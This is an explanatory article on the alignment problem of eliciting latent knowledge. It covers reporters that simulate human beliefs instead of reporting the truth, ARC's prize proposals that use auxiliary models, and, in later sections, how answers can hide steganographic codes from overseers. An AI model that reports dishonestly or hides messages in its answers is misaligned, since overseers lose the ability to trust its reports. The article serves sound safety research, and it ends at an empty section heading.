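# Training AI reporters to be truthful with auxiliary models, and how their reports can carry hidden information

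## The problem of getting a model to report what it knows

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a research problem in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what their developers intend. The problem is how to train an AI system to answer questions from the information it has computed internally, even when the people asking cannot check the answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem and gave its standard example in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report of the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

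Work on this problem often involves a predictor, the model whose internal knowledge people want to learn about, and a reporter, a second model or an added part of the first that is meant to state that knowledge in human terms. Developers can reward a reporter for answers they recognise as correct, but they most need answers about situations where they cannot tell whether the reporter is right.

### The diamond in the vault

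In the standard example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and actuators. The system is built around a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera will record if the system carries those actions out. People rate the predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure looks for action sequences with a high predicted rating. Some plans are simple enough for a person to follow, but many are too complicated, so the person can judge them only by the predicted video.

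A plan can produce a good-looking video without protecting the diamond, for example by leaving a convincing fake on the pedestal or by placing a screen that shows a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The search procedure selects plans by their ratings, so it will pick such a plan as readily as one that protects the diamond. Extra cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to depend on them because sufficiently sophisticated plans might defeat any set of sensors. They also thought it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself.

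They proposed using what the predictor has already worked out. The predictor has to compute something about the tampering to forecast correctly that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft, and in that sense it "knows" about the theft. They had no formal definition of knowledge, but they listed signs of it. The most telling sign is a feature of the predictor's computation that robustly tracks the fact in question and improves the forecasts by doing so.

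The reporter is an extra output on the predictor and shares most of its computation. It takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. With an honest answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", the raters could reject every plan that ends in a theft without understanding how the theft works.

### Two reporters that fit the same answers

The obvious way to train a reporter is to collect situations in which people are sure what happened, have them answer questions about those situations, and reward the reporter for giving the same answers. For instance, a weak AI could run the vault, so that any tampering is crude and visible. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible that a reporter trained this way would stay honest on harder questions, but they worried that nothing in the training guarantees it.

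To show why, they supposed that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a graph of variables in which arrows mark what depends on what and probabilities describe each dependence. The two nets need not share variables. The predictor might have one variable for every point in the room, giving what is at that point, while the human has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". Two very different reporters can bridge the gap:

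- The **direct translator** computes the human's variables from the predictor's. It goes through the points in the room, finds the diamond and sets the human variable accordingly.
- The **human simulator** takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

*ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of a contest for proposed solutions, compares the two reporters in a pair of worlds with identical video. The table adds a case in which a theft happens in plain view.

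| Situation | Camera shows | Confident human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Theft in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| Theft behind a hacked camera | Diamond | None available | No | Yes |

*Answers to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"*

Only the first two rows can enter the training set, and the reporters earn the same reward on both. More labels of this kind would not distinguish the reporters, because they would agree on those rows too. Labelling mistakes can even favour the wrong reporter, since the human simulator copies them and the direct translator loses reward for being right.

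Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for better labels. Suppose a human operator plans the tampering and then labels the result. The operator exploits one of a hundred weaknesses in the camera software, and an observer who thinks to check only three others sees nothing wrong. Training on the operator's label penalizes a reporter that imitates this observer. It doesn't penalize one that imitates an ideally thorough person who checks all hundred, and that reporter still misses any attack that relies on physics no human understands. AI assistants could teach people that physics, but the predictor may have learned what it knows with far fewer resources than explaining it would take. With any realistic amount of resources, people would then still understand less than the predictor. As a last resort, people could adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, but that model might have no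 variable for "diamond". Christiano and colleagues called the search for a correspondence between human concepts and those of such a model *ontology identification*, and considered it a crucial part of the problem.

Current work still frames the problem in terms of the same two reporters. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) conditions a language model on different levels of oversight quality during training, with the aim of drawing on the model's latent knowledge of an ideal evaluator once it is in use. The method depends on the model extrapolating beyond the evaluators that trained it, which the vault example gives reason to doubt.

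### Regularisers and the worst case

When two reporters give the same answers in training, something other than their answers has to decide between them. A regulariser is an extra term in the training loss, the number that training tries to make small:

loss = error on labelled questions + λ × penalty on the reporter

The penalty can depend on the reporter's size, its running time or which parts of the predictor it reads, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. If both reporters answer every labelled question correctly, training favours the one with the smaller penalty. The task is to find a penalty that is reliably smaller for the direct translator.

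Christiano and colleagues judged candidates through a game between two researchers, a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training method. The breaker responds with a scenario that describes how the predictor might work, how people might answer questions, and a bad reporter that would do at least as well in training as the direct translator. The scenario can be unlikely, but it must be coherent and physically possible. In it, the bad reporter must give a clearly wrong answer about something concrete, and the predictor must clearly have had the information to avoid the error. One such scenario is enough to reject the proposal.

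One proposal is to penalize complex reporters. This seems to favor the direct translator, which needs only a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones, whereas the human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning. The breaker responds with a bigger predictor. As the predictor describes the room in terms of molecules, then atoms, then fields, the dictionary grows while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. At some point the dictionary becomes the larger of the two, and the penalty then favors the human simulator.

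A similar objection applies to penalizing running time, but it is weaker because the direct translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made, while the human simulator has to make its own. This advantage holds only if the training questions require hard enough inference, and the authors left open whether they do.

Another idea is to penalise a reporter for reading results that the predictor computes late, since the predictor works out the video last. But suppose a robber rigs the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, though it is still undecided whether it is. A bad reporter can therefore answer "yes" before an honest one can answer.

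The case for such severe standards was that a method that works on systems of roughly human ability might fail soon afterwards, leaving no time to develop another. Researchers can also test many ideas on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment. But a counterexample doesn't show how often the failure would occur in real training. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution is possible.

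### A formal statement and an impossibility theorem

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) restated the informal 2021 argument with causal influence diagrams. These are Bayes nets with chance variables for the environment, decision variables for what an agent does, and utility variables for what training rewards. Arrows into a decision show what information the agent has when it makes that decision. The paper treats the predictor and reporter as a single agent, whose decision D is its answer to a question about some variable Y. If the developers cannot observe Y, it is latent for them, and the reward they give cannot depend on it directly.

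An answer is *truthful* if it equals the actual value of Y. It is *honest* if it is the most probable value under the agent's own model of the world, M, given what the agent observes:

Pr_M(Y = answer | observations) ≥ Pr_M(Y = y | observations), for every possible value y

A football referee who trusts a linesman and repeats his calls is always honest, because he reports what he believes, but if the linesman is right 99% of the time, the referee is untruthful once in a hundred calls. Friedl and colleagues proved that for a sufficiently capable agent with enough information, the honest answers and the truthful ones are the same. Rewarding such an agent for truthful answers would therefore reward honesty, if developers could always tell which answers were true.

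In practice, an evaluator E decides what counts as correct, and the agent earns a reward of 1 when its answer matches E's and 0 otherwise. An agent that always gives E's best guess is an *evaluation simulator*, a generalisation of the human simulator. If E makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that maximises its reward on all the training distributions becomes an evaluation simulator, because agreeing with the mistakes earns more reward than correcting them.

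The impossibility theorem covers the more favourable case of an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training. If the evaluator errs on at least one distribution of situations outside the training set, and the training strategy is *indifferent* between agents that perform optimally in training, meaning that as far as the developers know it could produce any of them, then training may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof compares two goals, giving the true answer and matching the evaluator. The same policies are optimal for both goals on every training distribution, so an agent with the second goal performs perfectly in training, but different policies are optimal on the distribution where the evaluator errs.

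This result generalises the vault table, but it is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Honest agents remain possible but are not guaranteed. The theorem depends mostly on indifference, the assumption that the training strategy does not favour one agent over another. It does not rule out attempts to make the strategy favour one, such as a regulariser or a reward that depends on the agent's internal computation. But indifference is relative to what the developers know, so a regulariser avoids the theorem's conclusion only if they have good reason to believe that it favours the honest agent, which is what ARC's game was meant to establish.

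Friedl and colleagues also assumed that the agent and developers share one set of variables, that the agent is not mistaken about what it observes, and that every question is about the value of a variable. The first assumption removes the mismatch of concepts that was a concern in the 2021 report, so the impossibility holds even in an easier setting. The result on learnable mistakes has further technical conditions, including that the agent's answer affects only its reward. The paper offers no solution, but lists feedback from interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal workings, as a direction for future research.

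### Activations, probes and bits

A reporter reads a neural network's internal state, which consists of activations. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector of numbers called the activation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write this vector as h, with d entries, in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

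The simplest instrument for reading an activation is a linear probe, which multiplies h by a matrix of learned weights W, adds a constant b and turns the result into a prediction:

prediction = g(W h + b)

Here g converts the raw output into, say, a probability. Researchers fit W and b on labelled examples without changing the network. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Bürger and colleagues ran true and false statements through Llama-3-8B, a small language model, and fitted a linear classifier to its activations. After some preprocessing, the classifier distinguished unambiguous truths from falsehoods with 94% accuracy using activations from layer 12.

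A probe's high accuracy shows that the information is present in the activation, but not that the network uses it. The probe may also be detecting something that merely correlates with the property of interest. As a check, Barez and colleagues recommend fitting the same kind of probe to random labels and reporting how much worse it does. Low accuracy does not prove that the information is absent. For example, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites work in which a nonlinear probe recovered the syntax of sentences better than linear ones did.

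A probe for truth also has the labelling problem. People supply its labels, and a direction in activation space that tracks what people would believe fits those labels as well as one that tracks the facts. *two challenges for elk* adds that a model's beliefs are hard to tell apart from its other representations.

Surprisal measures the amount of information in an event. An event with probability p has a surprisal of −log p, in bits if the logarithm has base 2 and in nats if it is the natural logarithm; one nat is about 1.44 bits. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) used surprisal to compare what language models register with what they report. While each of 19 models answered simple questions, the test software replaced every "the" in its output with an unrelated word such as "scarf". The average surprisal of the next eight tokens rose in all 19 models, by 0.06 to 0.54 nats compared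 with an untampered run. Depending on the model, between 1% and 46% of replies remarked that a word was out of place, but fewer than one in a thousand stated that a word had been substituted. Replies that did comment tended to attribute the word to a typo, a joke or the user. The experiment does not test honesty under questioning, because nobody asked the models what was going on and surprisal comes from output probabilities, not from activations. It does show that a disturbance can measurably change a model's output probabilities without appearing in what the model reports.

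Entropy is average surprisal:

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has none. A yes/no answer that is "yes" 90% of the time carries about 0.47 bits, which is the sum of 0.9 × 0.15 for "yes" and 0.1 × 3.32 for "no".

In the vault example, the difference between the two reporters can be measured in bits. Suppose that many plans lead to the same video of a safe diamond, and that one in ten of them hides a theft. The human simulator answers "yes" for every plan, which adds 0 bits of information to the video. The direct translator answers "no" for the thefts, which adds 0.47 bits. Many entrants in ARC's contest wanted to encourage that extra information by training a second, auxiliary model on the reporter's answers and rewarding the reporter when they proved useful. Natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text and back,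 put this arrangement into practice in 2026.

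## Rewarding reports that help a second model

In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy that handled every counterexample ARC had already described. An entry could win without solving the problem if ARC had to come up with a new counterexample to defeat it. The contest ran in January and February 2022. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and gave eight of those people a total of $70,000. By the end, ARC had received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in total, through 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each.

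Most of the prize-winning ideas involved an auxiliary model. ARC named 16 people or teams under this approach, more than under all the other approaches on its list combined. Its advice to entrants helps explain why so many chose it. ARC doubted that better data alone would be enough and expected that the loss would have to depend on the model's internal structure. The most plausible exception it could think of was making the loss computationally difficult to game, which the auxiliary-model proposals tried to do.

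### Why rewarding varied answers fails

A simpler proposal uses no auxiliary model. Only a direct translator's answers vary between worlds with identical video, so training could reward a reporter for answers that are hard to predict or that change when the predictor's internal state changes.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose people ask ten yes/no questions about the vault. The video settles six of them, and every reporter considered here gets those right. The other four are unsettled, which means a person could not determine the answers from the observations. The true answer to each of these four is "yes" with probability 0.9, independently of the other questions and of the video. The predictor has worked out all four answers.

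As in the earlier vault example, the human simulator always answers "yes", which adds 0 bits of information beyond the video. Honest answers add 0.47 bits per unsettled question, or about 1.9 bits for all four, so the honest reporter gets a higher reward for variety than the plain human simulator.

A dishonest reporter can also earn that reward by using the predictor's state as a random seed, the number from which a program generates random-looking choices. It works out how likely a person would consider each possible world after watching the video. It then uses the seed to pick one world according to those odds, and answers as if that world were real. In the example, it answers "yes" to each unsettled question nine times in ten, regardless of the truth.

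These answers change with the predictor's state, and nobody can predict them from the video, so they also score 1.9 bits. But each is right only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), while the human simulator is right 90% of the time by always answering "yes". A reporter that used the seed to toss a fair coin for each question would be right half the time and score 4 bits, more than twice the honest reporter's score.

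Penalties on size or running time don't make the idea work. When simulating a human is much simpler and faster than direct translation, so is simulating a human and then picking a world at random. The Alignment Research Center had already listed this counterexample, so the best proposals of this type received only honourable mentions.

### The objective with an auxiliary model

The repair is to reward only information that another model can use. Random answers are hard to predict, but they shouldn't help anyone do anything. Training then minimises a sum:

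loss = L_answers + λ × L_aux

L_answers is the reporter's error on questions that people can answer with confidence. L_aux is the auxiliary model's error on its own task when given the reporter's answers. L_aux replaces the penalty in the 2021 report's regularised loss and is again weighted by λ. Christiano and colleagues set λ to 0.1 for the regularisers they wrote out in pseudocode.

One step of training could go as follows:

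1. The predictor processes a situation and computes its activations.
2. A person asks a question whose answer they are sure of. The reporter answers, and the person's judgement of the answer gives L_answers.
3. The reporter answers more questions about the same situation, including unsettled ones.
4. The auxiliary model reads these answers and attempts its task, which gives L_aux.
5. Training adjusts the auxiliary model to reduce L_aux, and adjusts the reporter to reduce the whole sum.

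The third step doesn't require anyone to know the right answers. In the example, people can label only the six settled questions, so L_answers has no effect on what the reporter says about the other four. L_aux does affect those four answers, because they can help or hinder the auxiliary model even if nobody can check them.

If λ is zero, the objective is the original one, which does not distinguish between the two reporters. If λ is very large, the reporter may do better by answering a settled question wrongly when the wrong answer helps the auxiliary model enough.

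The auxiliary model in the example also sees the video. Otherwise the reporter could reduce L_aux just by describing what the camera shows, which a human simulator does well.

Training rewards both models for lowering L_aux, so it gives neither an incentive to expose the other. The Alignment Research Center warned entrants that, as breaker, it would usually imagine a model that chooses its outputs to minimise whatever loss the builder proposed. Under this objective, such a model would be a reporter that chooses its answers for their effect on the auxiliary model. True answers can reduce the auxiliary model's error, but the proposal needs them to reduce it the most, and answers that carry encoded information may reduce it more.

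### Choosing the task and limiting the auxiliary model

Designers have to choose what the auxiliary model does, how many answers it sees and how much computing it gets.

The most common choice in the contest was to have the second model guess the predictor's activations. Those activations contain whatever the predictor has computed about a situation, so almost any true statement about the situation could help. But they also contain a great deal that no human question covers, and the training rewards the reporter just as much for conveying that. Natural language autoencoders use this version of the task. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes how their training rewards an explanation when the activation rebuilt from it points in nearly the same direction as the original. However, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language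 Autoencoders* that extended training can hurt performance on some auditing tests.

Other entrants had the auxiliary model predict future observations. This rewards the reporter for reporting facts that will have visible effects, such as a weakness in the vault door that a robber is about to exploit, but gives much less reward for reporting some of the most important facts. ARC's list of difficult cases includes tampering that no later action can reveal, because a convincing simulation has replaced everything the camera and actuators were connected to. Then an auxiliary model given a false report that the diamond is safe predicts the video about as well as one given a true report of the theft.

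Another option is a task in the physical world, especially attacking or defending sensors. A model that has to protect a camera benefits from knowing that someone has already rigged it, so this task rewards reporting the kind of fact that the previous task can miss. It is harder to set up, because the auxiliary model needs an environment to act in and the designers need a way to score its success that doesn't rely on the sensors under attack.

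Some proposals gave the auxiliary model only a few answers, while others let it question the reporter freely until it had an essentially complete picture of the situation in human terms. With few answers, the reward covers few facts. If the auxiliary model in the example saw only the six settled answers, L_aux would give the reporter no incentive to answer the other four honestly. If it saw one unsettled answer, honesty would improve L_aux by at most 0.47 bits. Longer exchanges cover more facts, but they also leave more room for encoded information.

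The random-seed reporter can succeed again if the auxiliary model has enough computing power. Suppose the reporter scrambles the predictor's activations into four random-looking numbers between 0 and 1, and answers "yes" to an unsettled question when the corresponding number is below 0.9. These answers depend on the activations but have nothing to do with the vault. An auxiliary model with unlimited computing power could go through every set of activations compatible with the video, scramble each one, and discard those that would have produced different answers. This would give it 1.9 bits of information about the activations, the same amount as honest answers would. A model with limited computing power cannot do this search, so the scrambled answers are useless to it. The Alignment Research Center therefore considered the proposal most plausible when the auxiliary model has limited computing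 power.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives this idea a mathematical form. Standard information theory measures what an observer with unlimited computing could learn from a message. The paper instead fixes a set V of prediction methods that the observer is able to use, and measures how much the message improves the best prediction within that set. With the video as background, the measure becomes:

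usable information = H_V(target | video) − H_V(target | video, answers)

The target is what the auxiliary model has to predict, and H_V is the lowest average surprisal that any method in V can achieve from the inputs after the bar. The reporter cannot affect the first term, so if it reduces L_aux, the average surprisal of a fully trained auxiliary model, it increases the usable information in its answers by the same amount.

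Without any limit on V, this is ordinary mutual information, which processing a message can never increase (the data processing inequality). Processing can increase usable information, however. Decrypting an intercepted message adds no information in the ordinary sense, but it makes the contents usable for a reader who could not break the cipher. A direct translator does something similar when it turns activations into plain statements, while the random-seed reporter does the reverse.

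| Reporter | Answers to the four unsettled questions | Share correct | Bits added to the video | Bits usable by a weak auxiliary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain human simulator | Always "yes" | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Random-seed reporter | "Yes" nine times in ten, at random | 82% | 1.9 | About 0 |
| Honest reporter | The true answers | 100% | 1.9 | Up to 1.9 |

*Illustrative figures. The last column assumes that the auxiliary model has to guess the predictor's activations.*

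The last row includes "up to" because a model can be too weak to benefit from honest answers. It can use "the diamond is gone" only if it has learned how thefts affect whatever it is predicting. The proposal therefore needs a model strong enough to use plain statements but too weak to unscramble anything else. ARC hoped this could work because direct translation seems to put information into a particularly simple and useful form. But limiting the auxiliary model's computing power only rules out codes that are hard to read, and the model could learn a simple code as easily as plain language.

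### Forcing the prediction through questions and answers

In the objective above, an existing predictor forecasts the video on its own, and the auxiliary task is an addition. Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar won a prize for a design in which the forecast itself depends on the reporter's answers.

The model has two halves. The first, the reporter, processes the beginning of a video, builds an internal representation of the scene, and then answers questions. The second half has to predict the rest of the video without access to the beginning or to the reporter's activations. It can only generate questions and use the reporter's answers. This is an encoder-decoder design, in which an encoder turns the input into an intermediate form and a decoder works from that form alone. Here the intermediate form is the series of questions and answers, which acts as a bottleneck on the information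 that reaches the second half.

The training has three parts:

- The system as a whole learns from recorded videos. It predicts the second part of each one, and training reduces the difference from what the camera actually recorded.
- The second half also learns by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a reward, because choosing what to ask next is an action. Its reward comes from the same prediction error.
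- The reporter also trains on questions and answers from people, to keep the exchange close to natural language. As one way to enforce this, the designers suggested that the exchange should also work as input to a language model that answers questions about the observations.

The argument that training favors honesty depends on how much information each reporter passes on. The designers assumed that a direct translator loses nothing that human concepts can express. A human simulator passes on only what a person would believe, so it loses more of what the model has worked out. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a robber puts up a screen showing a picture of the diamond and takes the real one, and the screen later rips. Suppose the first part of the video ends before the rip. If the reporter gives only what a person would believe at that point, the second half of the model will predict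 an undisturbed view of the diamond. If the reporter mentions a screen under strain, the second half can predict the rip. If the training videos include enough events that only a model with superhuman understanding could foresee, the human simulator leads to worse predictions, and training should move away from it.

This would also deal with the mismatch between human concepts and the model's own, because the second half would have only human concepts to work with. The finished system would take no actions, but people could use its reporter while searching for plans with good outcomes.

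Krakovna, Varma and Kumar also described ways the design could fail. The reporter could hide information in its answers that people would not understand. Or the second half could ask the reporter what the input was. The reporter would then recite the video, the second half would reason about it on its own, and the reporter could remain a human simulator on every other question. The designers suggested penalizing long, high-entropy or unnatural exchanges.

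They also acknowledged that the bottleneck, especially a length penalty, could make the system worse at prediction than an ordinary model. They thought the drop in accuracy might be small if a brief summary, such as whether the diamond is in the room, is enough for a good prediction. That is believable for predicting whether a diamond will appear on camera, but less so for predicting the exact pattern of light on the floor, which is hard to describe in words. If the loss includes such details, it rewards the reporter for finding some way to send them.

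### Why usefulness to a person is not enough

One alternative is to replace the auxiliary model with a person, and reward the reporter when its answers help that person predict future video. People understand answers in their ordinary meaning, so they would have no private code with the reporter.

This fails when the camera has been hacked, which is the case that matters. Suppose a robber has taken the diamond and made the camera keep showing it. A person who hears "the diamond is safe" will correctly predict a video of a diamond, while a person who hears "the diamond is gone" will probably predict an empty pedestal and be wrong. The human simulator's answers already fit the predicted video, so the Alignment Research Center concluded that they would help a person predict it more than honest answers would.

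A human simulator needs more computation to do this, since it can't answer until the predictor has computed the future video. Penalising that extra computation has the same problem as in the earlier example of the robber who rigs the camera before deciding whether to steal, because there the dishonest answer is available first.

An auxiliary AI can avoid this failure because it learns from examples what each answer goes with. Given enough of them, it can learn that "the diamond is gone" sometimes goes with a video that shows a diamond. But it could also learn meanings for the answers that no person would give them.

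### Why outsourcing thought to a human model fails

Some entrants tried to make honest reporting useful to the predictor. Another AI, which reasons in human concepts possibly better than any human does, would do part of the predictor's work. Partway through the predictor's computation, the reporter would translate the predictor's current state into human terms. The other AI would draw conclusions from the translation, and the reporter would translate them back for the predictor to use in its forecast.

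A reporter that simulates a human seems to give the predictor no benefit. The predictor has to work out what a person would conclude before that conclusion can be passed on, so it has already done the work it was meant to delegate. An honest description of the situation could save the predictor some effort, but so could a made-up one. Suppose the predictor needs the result of a long calculation. The reporter could describe an imaginary room where a computer is running this calculation and everything that happens next depends on the output. To work out what happens in the room, the second model would have to do the calculation. The predictor would then get its result from a description that has almost nothing to do with the vault.

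*ELK Proposal*, a post published for discussion, develops the outsourcing idea in more detail. It assumes that designers have a perfect simulation of the person who labels the training data, in a network that training cannot change. For part of its thinking time, the predictor must encode its state into this human network, let the network reason for a while, and decode the result. When the predictor finishes, the same encoder puts its final state into the human network, and the reporter reads the answers from there.

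An encoder could cheat by just simulating a person's mistaken beliefs, but this wastes thinking time and so makes the predictions slightly worse. It could also translate honestly while the predictor still needs help, then switch to simulating a person for the final report. To prevent this, the proposal randomly varies when the hand-over happens and how long the human network runs during training, so that the encoder cannot distinguish the thinking stage from the reporting stage.

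Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, found a counterexample that these measures don't rule out. The encoder could compute what imaginary extra cameras would show and give the human network those videos instead of a translation. On the training examples, the videos would give the network an accurate picture of the room and help prediction about as much as honest translation. But a later plan could fool the imaginary cameras too. The predictor would then represent the diamond as missing, but every video given to the human network would show it in place, and the reporter would answer that it was safe.

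A commenter raised a more basic worry, that training might use the human network as a "reservoir", a fixed piece of machinery that happens to transform inputs in useful ways, regardless of what its states mean to people. The post's author agreed that the design as it stood would probably behave like this. *ELK Proposal* gives a 90% probability that every simple design has a counterexample.

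## How a report can carry hidden information

Steganography means hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking one, such as a letter whose real content is in the first word of each line. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) used the term for its main objection to the auxiliary-model proposals, which is that training could turn the reporter's answers about the vault into a code for other information that the auxiliary model learns to read. This could happen without anyone designing the code or either model intending to deceive, as long as the code earns a higher reward than honest answers do.

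### Encoding in wording and in unsettled answers

The simplest place to hide information is in the wording. A reporter can say that the diamond is on the pedestal in many ways. If it has sixteen acceptable phrasings for each answer, its choice among them can carry log₂ 16 = 4 bits, and ten answers can carry 40 bits. A person reading for meaning would notice nothing unusual, but the auxiliary model can learn what each phrasing corresponds to.

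Carrying information in the phrasing doesn't make the answers false, and an honest reporter could do it too. But it weakens the incentive to be honest, because once the phrasing has given the auxiliary model everything it needs for its task, true answers to unsettled questions no longer improve its performance. A human simulator with well-chosen phrasing then earns as much reward as a direct translator.

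A reporter can also put information in the answers themselves. In the earlier example with ten yes/no questions, people can check only six, so a human simulator can get those right and use the other four to describe the predictor's activations. Suppose four entries in the activation vector are each equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of each other and of the video. The reporter answers "yes" to the first uncheckable question if the first entry is positive and "no" if it is negative, and does the same for the other three questions and entries. The auxiliary model only has to learn which answer goes with which sign.

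These answers carry 4 bits, compared with 1.9 bits for honest ones, although they are right only half the time. Both reporters get the settled questions right, so L_answers does not distinguish them. The encoding reporter has the lower total loss for any positive λ, though a smaller λ narrows the gap.

ARC noted that the encoding has no such advantage if the true answers already have maximum entropy. For yes/no questions, this means that each answer is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", regardless of what the video shows and what the other answers are. The answers to the most important questions are usually much more predictable. If one plan in a hundred ends in a hidden theft, an honest answer to "Has the diamond been stolen?" carries 0.08 bits on average, while an arbitrary answer can carry a whole bit. This reward favours honest reporting of a theft less as thefts become rarer.

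### Choosing among possible worlds

Designers can try to prevent simple encoding by removing variation in wording and requiring answers to be consistent with each other. Arbitrary answers would soon contradict each other. For example, one answer might be that nobody opened the vault, and another that a robber left through its door.

ARC's harder counterexample is a reporter that meets both requirements. It considers the worlds that a person would think possible after seeing the video and picks one because its description carries the message. It then answers every question as if that world were real, and its answers are fluent and consistent with each other.

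The random-seed reporter also answers from an imaginary world, but it scrambles the activations before choosing that world, so a weak auxiliary model learns nothing from its answers. An encoding reporter can leave out the scrambling. In the toy example, it could use a different activation entry for each unsettled question and answer "no" only when that entry is in the highest tenth of its usual values. It would then answer "yes" nine times in ten, as often as a person would expect, and the auxiliary model could easily learn that "no" means a high value.

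| Reporter | Rule for the four unsettled questions | Share correct | Bits the auxiliary model can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reporter | Give the true answer | 100% | Up to 1.9 |
| Sign code | "Yes" if an activation entry is positive | 50% | 4 |
| Threshold code | "Yes" unless an activation entry is in its top tenth | 82% | 1.9 |

*Illustrative figures. The activation entries are independent of each other, of the video and of the true answers.*

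The threshold code carries no more bits than honest answers do, but it lets the reporter choose which bits to send. If the auxiliary model's score depends on how close its guess is to the real activations, information about entries that vary widely improves the score more than information about entries that hardly vary. The reporter can use the code to send information about the entries that improve the score most, while an honest reporter has to describe the vault truthfully.

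A reporter can send more information if it only has to avoid contradictions and doesn't have to match a person's odds. Suppose consistency rules out eleven of the sixteen possible sets of answers. By choosing freely among the remaining five, the reporter can send log₂ 5 bits, or about 2.3. Honest answers carry less than that unless all five sets are equally likely.

This would be harder in practice than it is with four yes/no questions. In a detailed world the facts constrain each other, so the reporter has to find a complete and plausible world for each message, and the auxiliary model has to recover the message from the description. ARC accepted that this might be intractable, but could imagine cases where it was not. In the simplest case, the reporter has to answer questions about the dark side of the moon. Events there have no bearing on the vault, so no answer about the vault can contradict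 a claim about them, and the reporter could make up whatever events encoded its message.

Designers can leave out questions that are obviously unrelated to the task, such as those about the moon, but they cannot leave out questions about tampering. Once a person suspects that someone has hacked the camera, they can no longer rely on the video to tell them who has been in the room or where the diamond is. The answers about these details can carry hidden information, and so can the answer about whether anyone tampered with the camera.

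Suppose a person considers sixteen worlds possible. In one, the camera works and the diamond is safe. In the other fifteen, someone has hacked the camera, and these worlds differ in how the robber got in and where the diamond went. A reporter that describes each of the sixteen equally often can send 4 bits per report, but it will report tampering fifteen times out of sixteen, whether or not there was any. If it has to match the person's odds, it may report tampering less often, but its reports will still be unrelated to the facts, so people couldn't use them to learn whether the diamond is safe, which is why they built the reporter.

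Language models can learn to hide messages in their choice of content. *Hand and Brain* describes models fine-tuned to encode messages in, for example, the algorithm used in a Python program or the narrative mode of a short story. Paraphrasing failed to remove the encoding wherever the researchers could measure it. But they trained the models specifically to hide messages, so the experiment doesn't show that rewarding useful answers would teach models to do so.

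### Honest reporting as one code among many

Both counterexamples follow from a more general argument. Let R be the set of reporters that the rules allow and that do equally well on the settled questions. The direct translator is a member of R, so

min L_aux(r) over all r in R ≤ L_aux(direct translator)

Honest reporting is one possible code, in which "the diamond is gone" means that the diamond is gone. Training compares it with every other permitted code only by the auxiliary model's error. The code with the lowest error must do at least as well as honest reporting on this measure. It may be honest reporting itself, but the objective doesn't guarantee that.

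The reward can therefore favour honesty only if the better codes are unavailable. They might be too hard to compute, too hard for training to find, or excluded by a further rule. A rule that removes codes from R but keeps the direct translator can reduce honesty's disadvantage but not increase it, which is the reasoning behind restrictions on wording and consistency.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, apply a similar argument to systems that turn activations into text and back. A good reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that it describes the activation correctly. Similarly, a library shelf mark is enough to find a book but may reveal nothing about its contents. They note that the reconstruction objective does not require readable text. The explanations stay in fluent English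 because of how training starts and a penalty for moving away from that starting point, neither of which checks whether the explanations are true.

### Could training find a code?

The inequality concerns the best reporter in the set, but actual training uses gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights in many small steps that each tend to reduce the loss. Gradient descent might never find a code, because the auxiliary model has nothing to decode until the reporter encodes something, and the reporter gains nothing by strengthening a pattern in its answers that the auxiliary model ignores.

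A chance correlation can be enough to overcome this. Suppose a reporter says "yes" and "no" equally often, and its answer matches the sign of some activation entry 60% of the time. The answer then carries 0.03 bits about the sign, and the auxiliary model can use it to reduce its error slightly. Training now rewards the reporter for every increase in the match rate, since the answer carries 0.12 bits at 70%, 0.53 bits at 90%, and a full bit at 100%. Honest answers can develop in the same way, so the result may depend on which correlations are present at the start.

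There is some evidence that simple codes are learnable. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) reported that some early runs, in which they had not first taught the models to summarise text, produced garbled text even as the reconstruction score rose. Garbled text is at least easy to notice. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found a less noticeable code, in which the wording was false but readable, in all five standard runs of a small synthetic test. Neither result involved a reporter that kept a detailed imaginary world consistent, so they provide little evidence about whether that harder encoding is learnable.

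### Training the two models together or separately

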